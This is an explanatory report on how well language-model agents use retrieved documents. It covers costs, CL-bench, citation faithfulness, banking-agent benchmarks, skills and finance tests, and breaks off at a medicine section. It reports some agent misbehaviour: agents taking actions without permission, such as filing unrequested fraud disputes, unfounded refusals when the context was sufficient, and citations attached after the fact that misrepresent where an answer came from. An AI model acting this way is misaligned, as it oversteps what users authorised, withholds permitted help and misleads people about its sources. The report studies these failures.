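Suppose the manuals for one production line contain 200,000 tokens, and a search returns ten passages of 280 tokens each, or 2,800 in all. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.8. Excluding the tokens in the question and answer, including all the manuals in the prompt costs $1.00 per question, while including only the retrieved passages costs 1.4 cents. The search adds a quarter of a cent at OpenAI's price of $2.50 per 1,000 file searches, listed in *Flagship models*.

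Repeated searches cost more than one might expect, because each call to the model includes all the earlier results again. After *n* searches, the total input is:

$$2{,}800 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 2{,}800 \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\ \text{tokens}$$

Retrieval can cost more than a longer prompt when an agent searches many times. Five searches cost 21 cents, but twelve cost $1.09, which is more than pasting the whole corpus into the prompt once. Agents on BrowseComp-Plus often searched more than twenty times.

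Prompt caching lowers both costs. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, twice the normal price for an hour, and a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. The table uses the five-minute rate and assumes the agent stores each batch of search results once and reuses it in every later call.

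| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus, first question | $1.00 | $1.25 |
| Whole corpus, each later question | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Five searches | $0.21 | $0.10 |
| Twenty searches | $2.94 | $0.62 |

Once the corpus is cached, reusing it costs about as much as five searches. A single search costs 1.4 cents, one-seventh as much as reusing the cached corpus.

The saving from caching depends on how often people ask questions. With a question every twenty minutes over an eight-hour shift, the one-hour cache brings the cost of the long prompt down to about 18 cents per question. If questions come every two hours, the cache expires before the next one and the plant would pay less without it. Changing one page also means paying to reprocess everything after it, so stable documents should come first in the prompt.

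Some providers also charge more for very long prompts. According to eesel AI's *OpenAI API pricing in 2026*, OpenAI doubles the input price of the entire request when a prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds 272,000 tokens. At the standard rate of $4 per million tokens, going one token over that threshold would raise the price of an uncached prompt from $1.09 to $2.18.

Condensing the material in advance makes each question cheaper but can lose details. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, compared cached long prompts with a memory system that uses a model to extract short facts from past conversations and retrieves them later. For conversations of about 100,000 tokens, the memory system became cheaper after roughly ten questions because of the upfront cost of extraction. On one test, it answered 49.0% of questions correctly, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5-mini with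 the full conversation. In one case, a user had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but the memory still contained the old number. Ordinary passage retrieval keeps the original wording and avoids the cost of extraction.

For valuable questions, accuracy matters much more than any of these prices. If a right answer saves the plant $500, as in the earlier example, an uncached long prompt is worth the extra 99 cents even if it is only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than a single search. A company that answers a million routine questions a month would pay almost $1 million more a month to use the long prompt.

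## Does a model use the right document correctly?

A model can answer wrongly even when the search has put page 212 in its context and the manual is accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 still lost 18 points when Sourati and colleagues gave it exactly the right pages. A model can overlook a requirement, misapply a rule or take a detail from a neighbouring passage. It can also answer from what it learned in training and cite page 212 afterwards, which looks the same as using the page correctly.

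### Learning from an unfamiliar document

CL-bench measures how well models learn something new from a document. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have learned in training. Some experts invented their material, such as the legal system of a fictional country. Others altered real material, or used obscure and very recent sources such as new product manuals. The experts then wrote 1,899 tasks that a model can solve from the contexts without searching. The average input is 10,400 tokens, about a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's context window.

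Each task has a list of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average and 31,607 across all tasks. GPT-5.1 grades the responses, and a response solves the task only if it meets every requirement.

To check that the tasks depend on the contexts, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a sample of 1,000 tasks without their contexts, and it solved 0.9%. With the contexts, it solved 23.7% of all the tasks, the best result among ten models, which averaged 17.2%. The table shows five of these models. The last three columns give the percentage of failed responses with each kind of error, and a response can have more than one kind.

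| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Ignored part of the context (%) | Misused the context (%) | Wrong format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 55.3 | 61.5 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 66.1 | 60.0 | 38.4 |

The better models tended to ignore less of the context, but they misused it about as often as the others.

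In one task, a user wanted a drone to deliver hazardous goods urgently in gusting wind and demanded a software function that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the documentation contains no such function. It offered a safe procedure instead, but left out the compulsory request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response was sensible but failed, meeting two of the four requirements.

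All-or-nothing scoring makes the results look worse than the typical response. If a model met each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only 44% of tasks with 16 requirements. This standard suits work in which one omission can be dangerous, such as leaving "isolate the pump" out of a technician's instructions. It suits work less well when a response can fail for having the right instructions in the wrong format, which probably isn't dangerous.

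### Requirements that the question does not mention

A July 2026 follow-up by Zhong, Li and colleagues, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, examined which requirements models miss. It found that GPT-5.1, at a lower reasoning setting, solved 22.6% of the tasks but met 76% of the individual requirements. The paper separates requirements about facts from "specifications", which are local rules about the form, order or checking of an answer. In one example, the user asks for a log of anomalies in a stream of events, and the context requires the log to include a particular warning phrase whenever an event number is missing. A model that notices the missing number but leaves out the phrase fails the task.

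Specifications made up 55% of all requirements and facts 23%, while the rest were ambiguous. Among the 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by a single requirement, 75% of the missed requirements were specifications. Zhong and colleagues conclude that specifications are a key bottleneck, but their figures suggest that specifications are not especially hard. GPT-5.1 met about 77% of specifications, averaged over the eight kinds they list, which is roughly its rate for requirements in general. Specifications probably cause so many failures partly because they are so common.

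A reader could infer only 23% of the specifications from the user's question, although nearly all of them could be traced to the context. As with the plant's sign-off rules, the question gives a retriever little to match, and this explains why better search did not help. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods, including Self-RAG, RAPTOR and GraphRAG, and none beat giving GPT-5.1 the whole context by more than a point.

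Zhong and colleagues got better results by having the model look for the rules first:

1. The model reads the task and context and lists every rule that the answer must follow.
2. It writes a draft with the list in front of it.
3. It checks the draft against each rule.
4. It repairs any violations.

This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. Lists from other tasks pushed the score below the original, and spending the same amount of computing on general self-criticism brought no gain, so the lists themselves seem to matter. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a model turns the context into written skills before answering. This approach raised GPT-4.1's score on CL-bench from 11.1% to 16.5%.

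Scores are also low on two companion tests. CL-bench Life replaces the experts' documents with everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activity. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* lists 405 tasks, and BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 22.2% of them. In *CLBench-V*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on contexts that include figures, maps and scanned pages, and the best overall score was 28 out of 100. None of these results covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may well do better.

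### Long inputs and the position of the answer

*Lost in the Middle* (2024) found that models made less use of information in the middle of a long input than of information near the start or end. Wei and colleagues note that a context window can therefore hold more text than the model uses effectively.

Newer models seem less sensitive to where the answer appears, at least over short distances. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed the answer to a trivia question near the beginning, middle or end of a passage. The average accuracy of seven large models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, was between 89 and 92% for every position. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models could probably answer many of the questions without the passage, and moving a fact within one passage is a much smaller change than moving it within a 300-page manual.

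Models still do worse with longer contexts on CL-bench. Most solved 25 to 35% of tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but only 5 to 10% of those with more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, solving 16.2% of tasks. Dou and colleagues did not set the same tasks at different lengths, so harder material in the longer contexts may explain part of the drop. Extra reasoning tended to help more with long contexts than with short ones.

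These length effects are compatible with the advantage Banerjee and colleagues found for long prompts, because a missing passage can do more harm than extra text.

### Passages that resemble the right one

The harm from an unhelpful passage depends on how relevant it looks. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave small models five passages per question and replaced one with a passage from an unrelated question. The models cited the unrelated passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.

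The Gemini models' results in the tests by Sourati and colleagues suggest that distractors are harder to ignore. The entry for E-4170 would be a particularly strong distractor because it also explains a fault code and tells the technician what to do. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) argues that ordinary tests reward a shortcut, picking something of the right type without connecting the evidence. A question that asks for a repair instruction can't reveal this shortcut if the context contains only one such instruction.

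*COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives a clearer measurement, using a memory system that stores corrections from earlier tasks and offers them to an agent in similar situations. Compared with no corrections, well-matched ones raised scores by 18.5 and 8.2 points in two sets of results. When the researchers shuffled the corrections among situations, scores fell by about one point, although each correction was still valid for its original task. When shuffled corrections changed the agent's actions, about 80% of the changes were harmful, compared with about 10% for matched corrections.

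### When the documents are not enough

A passage can be relevant and true without containing enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (2024) introduced the label "sufficient" for a context that does contain enough to give a definite answer. A person or a language model judges sufficiency from the question and the passages, without seeing the correct answer.

Suppose the technician asks whether the plant has the part that E-4107 calls for. Page 212 is relevant but not sufficient, because it only refers to Appendix C, which is not sufficient without the stock figures. The label separates two errors that an accuracy score combines. A model that answers wrongly from a sufficient context has misread it or reasoned badly, while one that answers from an insufficient context should have searched again or said it didn't know. According to *Sufficient Context*, the strongest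 models of 2024 did well when the context was sufficient but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it was not.

Models sometimes decline to answer even when the context is sufficient. On CL-bench, where every context is supposed to be sufficient, up to 3.3% of failed responses were refusals, typically citing too little information. A system that abstains more will therefore lose some answers it could have given. For an agent, though, wrongly judging the context insufficient often means only one more search.

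### Correct, grounded and caused by the document

Suppose the manual specifies 45 newton-metres for the bolts on the seal housing, a common figure for pumps of that size. The agent answers "45 newton-metres, see page 88". The answer is correct because it matches the facts, and grounded because page 88 supports it. But the model might have given the same figure even if page 88 had listed 52, in which case the page did not cause the answer.

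The difference matters when the manufacturer changes the figure in the manual, because a model that happened to agree with the old page may keep answering 45. A grounded answer can also be wrong if the document is wrong, which a later section covers.

Most tests of citations measure whether the cited documents support the answer. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statements. Citation recall is the share of statements that have a supporting citation. Suppose the agent replies to the question about E-4107 with four statements:

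| Statement | Page cited | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The flush pressure is too low. | 212 | Yes |
| Clean the strainer. | 212 | Yes |
| Isolate the pump first. | 214 | No |
| Check the pressure before restarting. | None | – |

Two of the three citations are right, so precision is 67%. Two of the four statements have proper support, so recall is 50%. A model can raise its precision by citing only the easiest statements, which is why researchers report both figures. (Citation errors in legal and medical products come up in a later section.)

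Neither figure shows where an answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany from parametric knowledge, then finds a retrieved document that supports the answer and cites it. The citation is correct, but the document did not affect the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

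Their test for post-rationalization, which Khan and Bhuyan repeated with small open models, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one sentence and add them to a passage which that sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether the sentence now cites the altered passage.

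In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

The citation moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 9 to 15% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on web passages. Without the added words, the citation would have stayed the same, so they account for the whole effect. Search-R1 and two similar agents, all trained from the same base model, did no better overall. Their training rewarded correct answers regardless of what the model cited.

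Wallat and colleagues reported a much higher figure, up to 57%, but the two figures are not comparable because Wallat's team tested a different, larger model and counted only answers in which the added words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan found that the model often repeats those words even when nobody has added them anywhere, because they come from its own answer.

A citation that moves this easily is poor evidence of where the answer came from. But the test does not show that the original answer came from parametric knowledge, because the model may have learned Ledger's name from the article and then chosen the citation by matching words.

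### Removing or changing the evidence

To find out whether a document caused an answer, one can take the document away. For a question *q*, a set of passages *D* and an answer *a*, the effect of a passage *d* is the change in the probability of the answer:

$$\text{effect}(d)=P(a\mid q,D)-P(a\mid q,D\setminus\{d\})$$

If the model outputs "clean the strainer" 95% of the time with page 212 and 5% without it, the page's effect is 90 percentage points. For a question about the capital of Germany, the effect of a retrieved document is probably close to zero, even if the citation is good.

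*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives a small example. One passage says that Mara Lin founded the Cedar Museum, and another gives her birthplace. When the researchers removed the second passage and asked for the founder's birthplace, the trained agent replied that the evidence did not include it. A model should respond this way if its original answer depended on the missing passage.

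An answer that stays the same after a document is removed is harder to interpret. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) reports that deleting the stored note behind an agent's answer changed the answer in 68% of the cases measured. In some of the remaining cases, another note may have contained the same fact. If pages 212 and 250 both tell the technician to clean the strainer, removing either page alone has no effect, even though the answer may depend entirely on the two pages together.

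Changing a fact avoids some of this difficulty, provided the researcher changes every copy. *Search From the Start* (2026) edited passages to support false values, such as 1889 instead of 1879 for Einstein's birth year, and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the false value. This measurement can detect an influence too weak to change the final answer. The result also doesn't depend on the quality of the search, because the edited passage is already in the context (*FIDES*, 2026).

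Zhou and colleagues made similar edits and looked at questions that each model had answered correctly without documents. On one set of trivia questions, the seven large models switched to the false answer about 10% of the time when the prompt let them rely on what they already knew, and 22% of the time when it told them to treat the documents as the primary source. Search-R1 switched 41% of the time with the first prompt and 50% with the second. So when a large model already knows a fact, a passage that states it may have little effect on the answer, and the size of that effect depends partly on how the prompt is worded.

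A changed answer can also mislead, because it may reflect reasoning from the new evidence, mere copying, or confusion caused by the edit (*Search-G1*, 2026). *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) shows why tests should also include cases where the answer should stay the same. The researchers withdrew a piece of supporting evidence after the model had answered. On one dataset, models that answered without step-by-step reasoning were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. Step-by-step reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5%. Testing only cases where the answer should change would have made the models look very responsive to evidence, when they were often just abandoning their answers.

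The plant could apply both checks to the question about the bolts. In a test copy of the manual, an engineer would change 45 newton-metres to 52 on page 88 and ask the question again. The answer should change to 52. The engineer would then restore page 88, change an unrelated figure on page 90, and ask again. The answer should be 45.

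## How reliably do agents complete tasks that depend on retrieved knowledge?

After an agent reads page 212 correctly, it still has to reserve the right strainer and change nothing else in the stockroom database. Tests of this kind of work check both what the agent found and what it did. In one detailed test from early 2026, agents failed most tasks even when they had exactly the right documents.

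### A bank whose tools appear only in its documents

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in customer service at a fictional bank. The bank's 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in total, describe its products and internal procedures. Each of the 97 tasks is a conversation with a customer, played by GPT-5.2 from a script. On average, a task requires information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls.

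The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51, for jobs like opening an account or waiving a fee, appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right document can't use the tool it describes.

At the end of the task, a program compares the bank's database with the state it should be in. An agent fails if it explains the policy correctly but opens the wrong account, or if it does everything the customer asked but also files a dispute nobody requested.

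In one task, a customer wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. A successful agent follows the bank's retention protocol:

1. It verifies the customer's identity.
2. It checks for pending disputes and replacement cards, either of which would prevent the closure.
3. It finds an unpaid balance of $75 and, with the customer's agreement, pays it from their checking account.
4. It checks whether the customer has tried to close the card in the past year, in which case the bank makes no offer.
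5. It asks why the customer wants to leave and logs the reason.
6. It offers to waive the fee for a year, because the customer has had the card for more than two years, and records the waiver with the right expiry date.

The customer doesn't know the waiver exists, so nothing in the request points to it. The agent has to find the protocol by searching for what the bank does when someone wants to close a card.

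Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that an agent could complete each one using only its gold documents and the tools those documents describe. Missing information is therefore unlikely to explain failures in the gold condition.

### How much searching helps

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with each model set to high reasoning. The embeddings column is for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. In the shell condition, the agent searched the documents as files with commands such as `grep`.

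| Model | No documents | Whole corpus | BM25 | Embeddings | Shell | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0 | 11.9 | 24.5 | 24.7 | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 | – | 17.8 | 19.6 | 24.7 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3 | 8.8 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8 | 11.1 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 33.2 |

Agents given no documents score above zero only because they can pass two tasks that check whether they invent information the bank doesn't have.

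For Claude Opus 4.5, one can compare what shell search added with what perfect retrieval would have added:

$$\frac{24.7-2.3}{39.7-2.3}=\frac{22.4}{37.4}\approx 60\%$$

Searching gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 60% of the gain that perfect retrieval would give, compared with 77% for GPT-5.2 and 46% for Gemini 3 Pro. But even with perfect retrieval, Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed in only 15 more of every 100 attempts than it does by searching, and 60 would still fail.

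GPT-5.2 scored only about half as high with the whole corpus in its prompt as it did with search. (Claude Opus 4.5's context window was too small to hold the corpus.) Banerjee and colleagues found the opposite with research papers, but their retriever could search only once, while the banking agents could search any number of times. The bank's documents also contain many distractors, such as savings accounts in tiers from Bronze to Diamond Elite. One task has four notices about promotions, and the agent has to work out today's date to tell which ones have expired.

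Agents that found more of the gold documents did not reliably complete more tasks. With shell search, Claude Opus 4.5 got 62% of the documents' content into its context and GPT-5.2 got 46%, yet the two models succeeded about equally often. Shi and colleagues also found that neither adding a reranker nor returning 20 documents per search instead of 10 significantly changed the success rate.

The search method affected how long the customer waited. With the shell, GPT-5.2 took an average of 26 minutes per task, compared with three minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of this difference comes from the providers' server speeds, but GPT-5.2 also ran more than twice as many commands.

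### Why the banking agents failed

Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed attempts, then grouped the explanations. About 23% of failures involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and never looked at other accounts.

In another 14.5%, the agent misjudged how products affect one another. For example, when a customer wanted the highest interest on savings, many agents recommended an account that paid extra to holders of a particular credit card, although a different account paid more without any card.

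About 5% of failures came from agents taking steps in the wrong order. For example, a customer might want to close a savings account and then open a business account, but the bank refuses business accounts to anyone with a closed account. The agent has to connect rules from separate documents and open the business account first. In another 4%, the agent accepted a customer's claim without checking it, such as a claim that the bank had approved a dispute that was still under review.

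These four groups cover less than half of the failures, but they show why the gold documents weren't enough. An agent can have both account rules in its context and still miss that one affects the other.

### Succeeding every time

A bank needs its agent to handle a request correctly for every customer who makes it. Shi and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all of *k* independent attempts. The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task on each attempt, its pass^4 is 6% and its pass@4 is 94%.

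With four attempts at each task, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{c_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{4}{k}$$

where *n* is the number of tasks and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the number of successful attempts at task *i*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. A task with three successes adds 3/4 to the sum for pass^1, 1/2 for pass^2, 1/4 for pass^3 and nothing for pass^4.

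For GPT-5.2 with embeddings, pass^k falls from 24.7% for one attempt to 17.0% for two, 14.4% for three and 13.4% for four. If all the tasks were equally hard, pass^4 would be 0.247<sup>4</sup>, or only 0.4%. The agent must therefore be reliable at a few tasks and hopeless at many others. Working backwards from the published percentages gives the number of tasks of each kind:

| Model and condition | pass^1 (%) | pass^4 (%) | Tasks solved every time | Sometimes | Never |
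|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, embeddings | 24.7 | 13.4 | 13 | 27 | 57 |
| GPT-5.2, shell | 25.5 | 9.3 | 9 | 29 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, shell | 24.7 | 9.3 | 9 | 35 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, gold | 39.7 | 26.8 | 26 | 28 | 43 |

Even with the gold documents, Claude Opus 4.5 never solved 43 of the 97 tasks, and more attempts would not have helped much with those. It solved another 28 in some attempts, so those were within its ability.

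Four successes in a row are still fairly weak evidence of reliability, since an agent with an 80% chance of completing a task will achieve them 41% of the time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) measured pass^20, which requires success on all 20 attempts, on 507 business tasks in areas such as retail, insurance and IT support. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of tasks on a single attempt and had a pass^20 of 47.5%, while Kimi K3 fell from 57.4% to 17.6%. The gap between the models grew from nine points to thirty, so single-attempt scores would badly understate the difference for a company that needs consistent results.

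Guy also found that many failed attempts made valid changes to the database and ended normally, so a plant could not rely on error messages to detect when its agent had reserved the wrong strainer.

### Results from newer models

Sierra, the company whose researchers built the banking test, has since tested newer models on it. These agents could choose among BM25, embeddings and the shell. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.5 did best, with a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. Using search, it came close to what Claude Opus 4.5 had achieved when given the gold documents.

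The pass^4 score has risen by about half from the best at launch, which was 13.4% for GPT-5.2 with embeddings. Sierra describes the score as more than double the 9.3% at launch, but that was the result for GPT-5.2 with shell search, which had the best pass^1.

GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 with fewer searches per task (9.1 compared with 19.4). Its queries were more specific, and it searched again when the conversation changed, for example looking up the rules for handing over to a human when a customer became frustrated. Weaker agents tended to search at the start and then work from what they found. Sierra also found that many models completed the expected actions and then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a request for a new card.

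Scores have since passed 50%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Some of the rise may come from changes to the test. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted revised tasks and a corrected grader. The earlier grader had made errors on attempts where the agent ran into trouble and recovered.

The following month, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 workflows in areas such as finance, sales and support. The agent again has to discover its tools, which here are the programming interfaces of simulated business applications. GPT-6 Astra completed an average of 68.5% of the objectives per workflow, with a workflow scored as zero if the agent broke any of the test's safety rules. It completed every objective without a violation in only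 41.6% of workflows, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1%.

### Do written procedures help?

Many of the banking failures were procedural, and skills are meant to supply procedures. PayPal had a similar problem with an internal assistant that answers business questions. The assistant already had access to reliable data, but it lacked the definitions, query patterns and analytical steps that PayPal's employees use to turn data into answers. According to PayPal, adding this knowledge raised the assistant's accuracy from 43% to 95% with the same underlying model (Plumb, 2026).

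*SkillsBench*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), measured the effect of skills across many fields. They collected 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist one to four hours, and ran each with and without expert-written skills. Automatic tests checked the results. The instructions never named the skills, so the agent had to notice and open them itself. The researchers also rejected skills that contained the answer to a particular task.

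Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5%. The table shows some of the combinations.

| Harness and model | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 61.2 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1 | 53.1 |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0 | 20.1 |

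GLM 5.1 gained the most from skills, and with them it did better than GPT-5.5 without them. The weakest model gained very little, perhaps because it couldn't carry out the instructions. The gain also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same in both harnesses without skills, but with skills it scored eight points higher in Claude Code than in the other harness.

Skills helped most in natural science, where the average score rose by 28.8 points, and least in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6). Li and colleagues suggest that models already know more of the procedures in fields their training covered well. For industrial and physical systems, the category closest to pump maintenance, the score rose from 23.9% to 39.6%. Short, focused skills worked better than exhaustive ones.

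The average gain probably overstates how much skills would help on a typical task. The researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, since those tasks couldn't help compare skills. A company writing skills for its own work doesn't select its tasks this way, and some of its skills will turn out to be useless.

Agents can't make up for missing skills by writing their own. Li and colleagues had three agents write skills before starting each task, and all three scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened what it had written. In other cases, writing the skill took effort away from the task, or the agent confidently wrote a skill that was wrong. This is roughly what one would expect if the missing procedure was never in the model's parameters.

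### Finding a skill among 34,000

In SkillsBench, the relevant skills are already in the agent's folder. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested what happens when they are not. They also argue that the SkillsBench skills fit their tasks too closely. In one task, the agent must find the days on which rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. The three skills for this task explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds and how to count the days. Together they give the steps for finding the answer, though none of them contains it.

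Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 skills from open-source projects and used 84 of the SkillsBench tasks. They then made the conditions more realistic one step at a time. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Skills available to the agent | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Expert skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4 |
| Expert skills, loaded if the agent chooses | 51.2 |
| Expert skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5 |
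| Five skills the agent finds in the full collection, expert skills included | 40.1 |
| Five skills the agent finds in the collection without the expert skills | 38.4 |
| None | 35.4 |

The benefit of the skills shrinks from 20 points to 3. The largest single drop, 7.7 points, came from adding distracting skills to a folder that still held the right ones. Claude Opus 4.6 loaded all the expert skills in 49% of attempts when it could choose which to load, and in 31% when distractors were present. The agent chooses skills by their descriptions, so if the right skill's description is vague, it can easily pick a distractor that sounds closer to the task.

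Li and colleagues concluded that discovering skills is usually not the bottleneck, which seems to contradict this. But they counted discovery as successful if the agent opened any one of the task's skills, and they added no distractors.

Searching for skills also works differently from searching for fault codes. A task about river flooding, for example, may share few words with a skill about downloading sensor data. When the agent could use only keyword search, its top five results included 27% of the expert skills on average. With embedding search it found 63%, and with both kinds of search over the full text of the skills it found 66%. A single embedding search using the task description found 47%, so letting the agent revise its queries helped.

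When the collection did not include the expert skills, two weaker models did slightly worse with skills from it than with no skills. Kimi K2.5 fell from 21.8% to 19.8% and Qwen3.5 from 20.5% to 19.7%. These differences amount to a few attempts each and may be due to chance, but Liu and colleagues think the models did worse because they followed unhelpful instructions in irrelevant skills.

An agent can recover some of the lost benefit by adapting the skills it retrieves. Liu and colleagues had an agent explore the task with the retrieved skills, then rewrite them to fit before solving it. This helped substantially when the retrieved skills were reasonably relevant and much less when they were not. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work that doesn't come with expert skills, searching for skills and adapting them raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 65.5%.

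### Project rules and changed commands

Coding agents can avoid the problem of choosing skills by using an instruction file kept in a software project's repository, the shared folder that holds its code. Many harnesses load this file at the start of every session. It might explain how to run the tests or forbid changes to a certain folder. Telling an agent to load all the expert skills is roughly equivalent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored four points higher when told to do this than when it chose for itself. However, those skills suited the task, whereas an instruction file has to serve every task in the project and takes up context even when it is irrelevant. A plant might put its sign-off rules in such a file and leave the instructions for individual pumps in skills.

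A model's knowledge of software libraries and tools can also be outdated. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, replaced its command-line program `huggingface-cli` with `hf`, but a model trained on years of pages about the old program may well keep using it. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the agent must fix a broken script that uses the old commands, with the help of a skill that explains the new ones. Two sets of grading criteria check whether the script does its job and whether the agent followed the skill, for example by removing every use of the old program and never passing a password-like token on the command line.

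The same researchers built about 1,000 tasks from 500 real skills and graded how closely 19 combinations of model and harness followed the instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88 out of 100 and GLM 5.1 scored 85, while Kimi K2.6 and several others scored between 57 and 60. An agent given the current documentation may therefore still use the old commands.

These scores measure how closely agents follow a skill more than how much the skill helps. The researchers drew the tasks from the skills and used a language model to grade the results. They work for Tessl, which runs a registry of skills. They also excluded skills that need an existing repository, so the results may not apply to a large project with its own conventions.

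### Why agents score higher in financial research

Agents appear to do much better at financial research than at the banking tasks, where the best score at launch was 25.5%. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a test of core tasks for financial analysts, with 69.5% accuracy, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.9%.

Much of that 44-point difference comes from comparing models of different ages. Qwen3.8 Max scored 51.3% on the revised banking tasks, and a September version of it scored 58.8% on Finance Agent, a gap of about 8 points.

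The tasks themselves may explain the rest. An analyst's question typically ends in an answer, so an agent can still correct a mistake before answering. In the banking tasks, the agent may have already closed an account by mistake. Models were also trained on a lot of text about real companies and standard accounting terms, so they probably understand a financial question well enough to search for the right things, but they were not trained on the invented bank's rules on closed accounts.

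The most capable models have only a small advantage on Finance Agent. Inkling 2 Small scored 67.5% at $0.18 per question, less than two points below Claude Fable 5.2, which cost $4.83. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $7.98 and ranked 27th with 60.8%. But the ranking uses accuracy, not pass^k, and models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they succeed on all k attempts at a task, as Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 did on Guy's business tasks.

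## What have tests in medicine, law and science found?

Judging a treatment recommendation or a legal argument usually takes an expert, whereas a program can check whether a banking agent opened the right account. In medicine, retrieval helped a great deal when the corpus contained the answer and the model didn't already know it, but it made at least one strong model worse at diagnosing published cases. In law, commercial tools from 2024 gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between a sixth and a third of questions, and the best agent in a 2026 test got everything right on only 43%. In science, two systems from 2024 matched or beat human experts on particular tasks.

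Most of the medical systems were fixed pipelines that searched once per question. An agent can search again after a bad result, so it may avoid some of these systems' failures.

### Questions that a medical guideline answers

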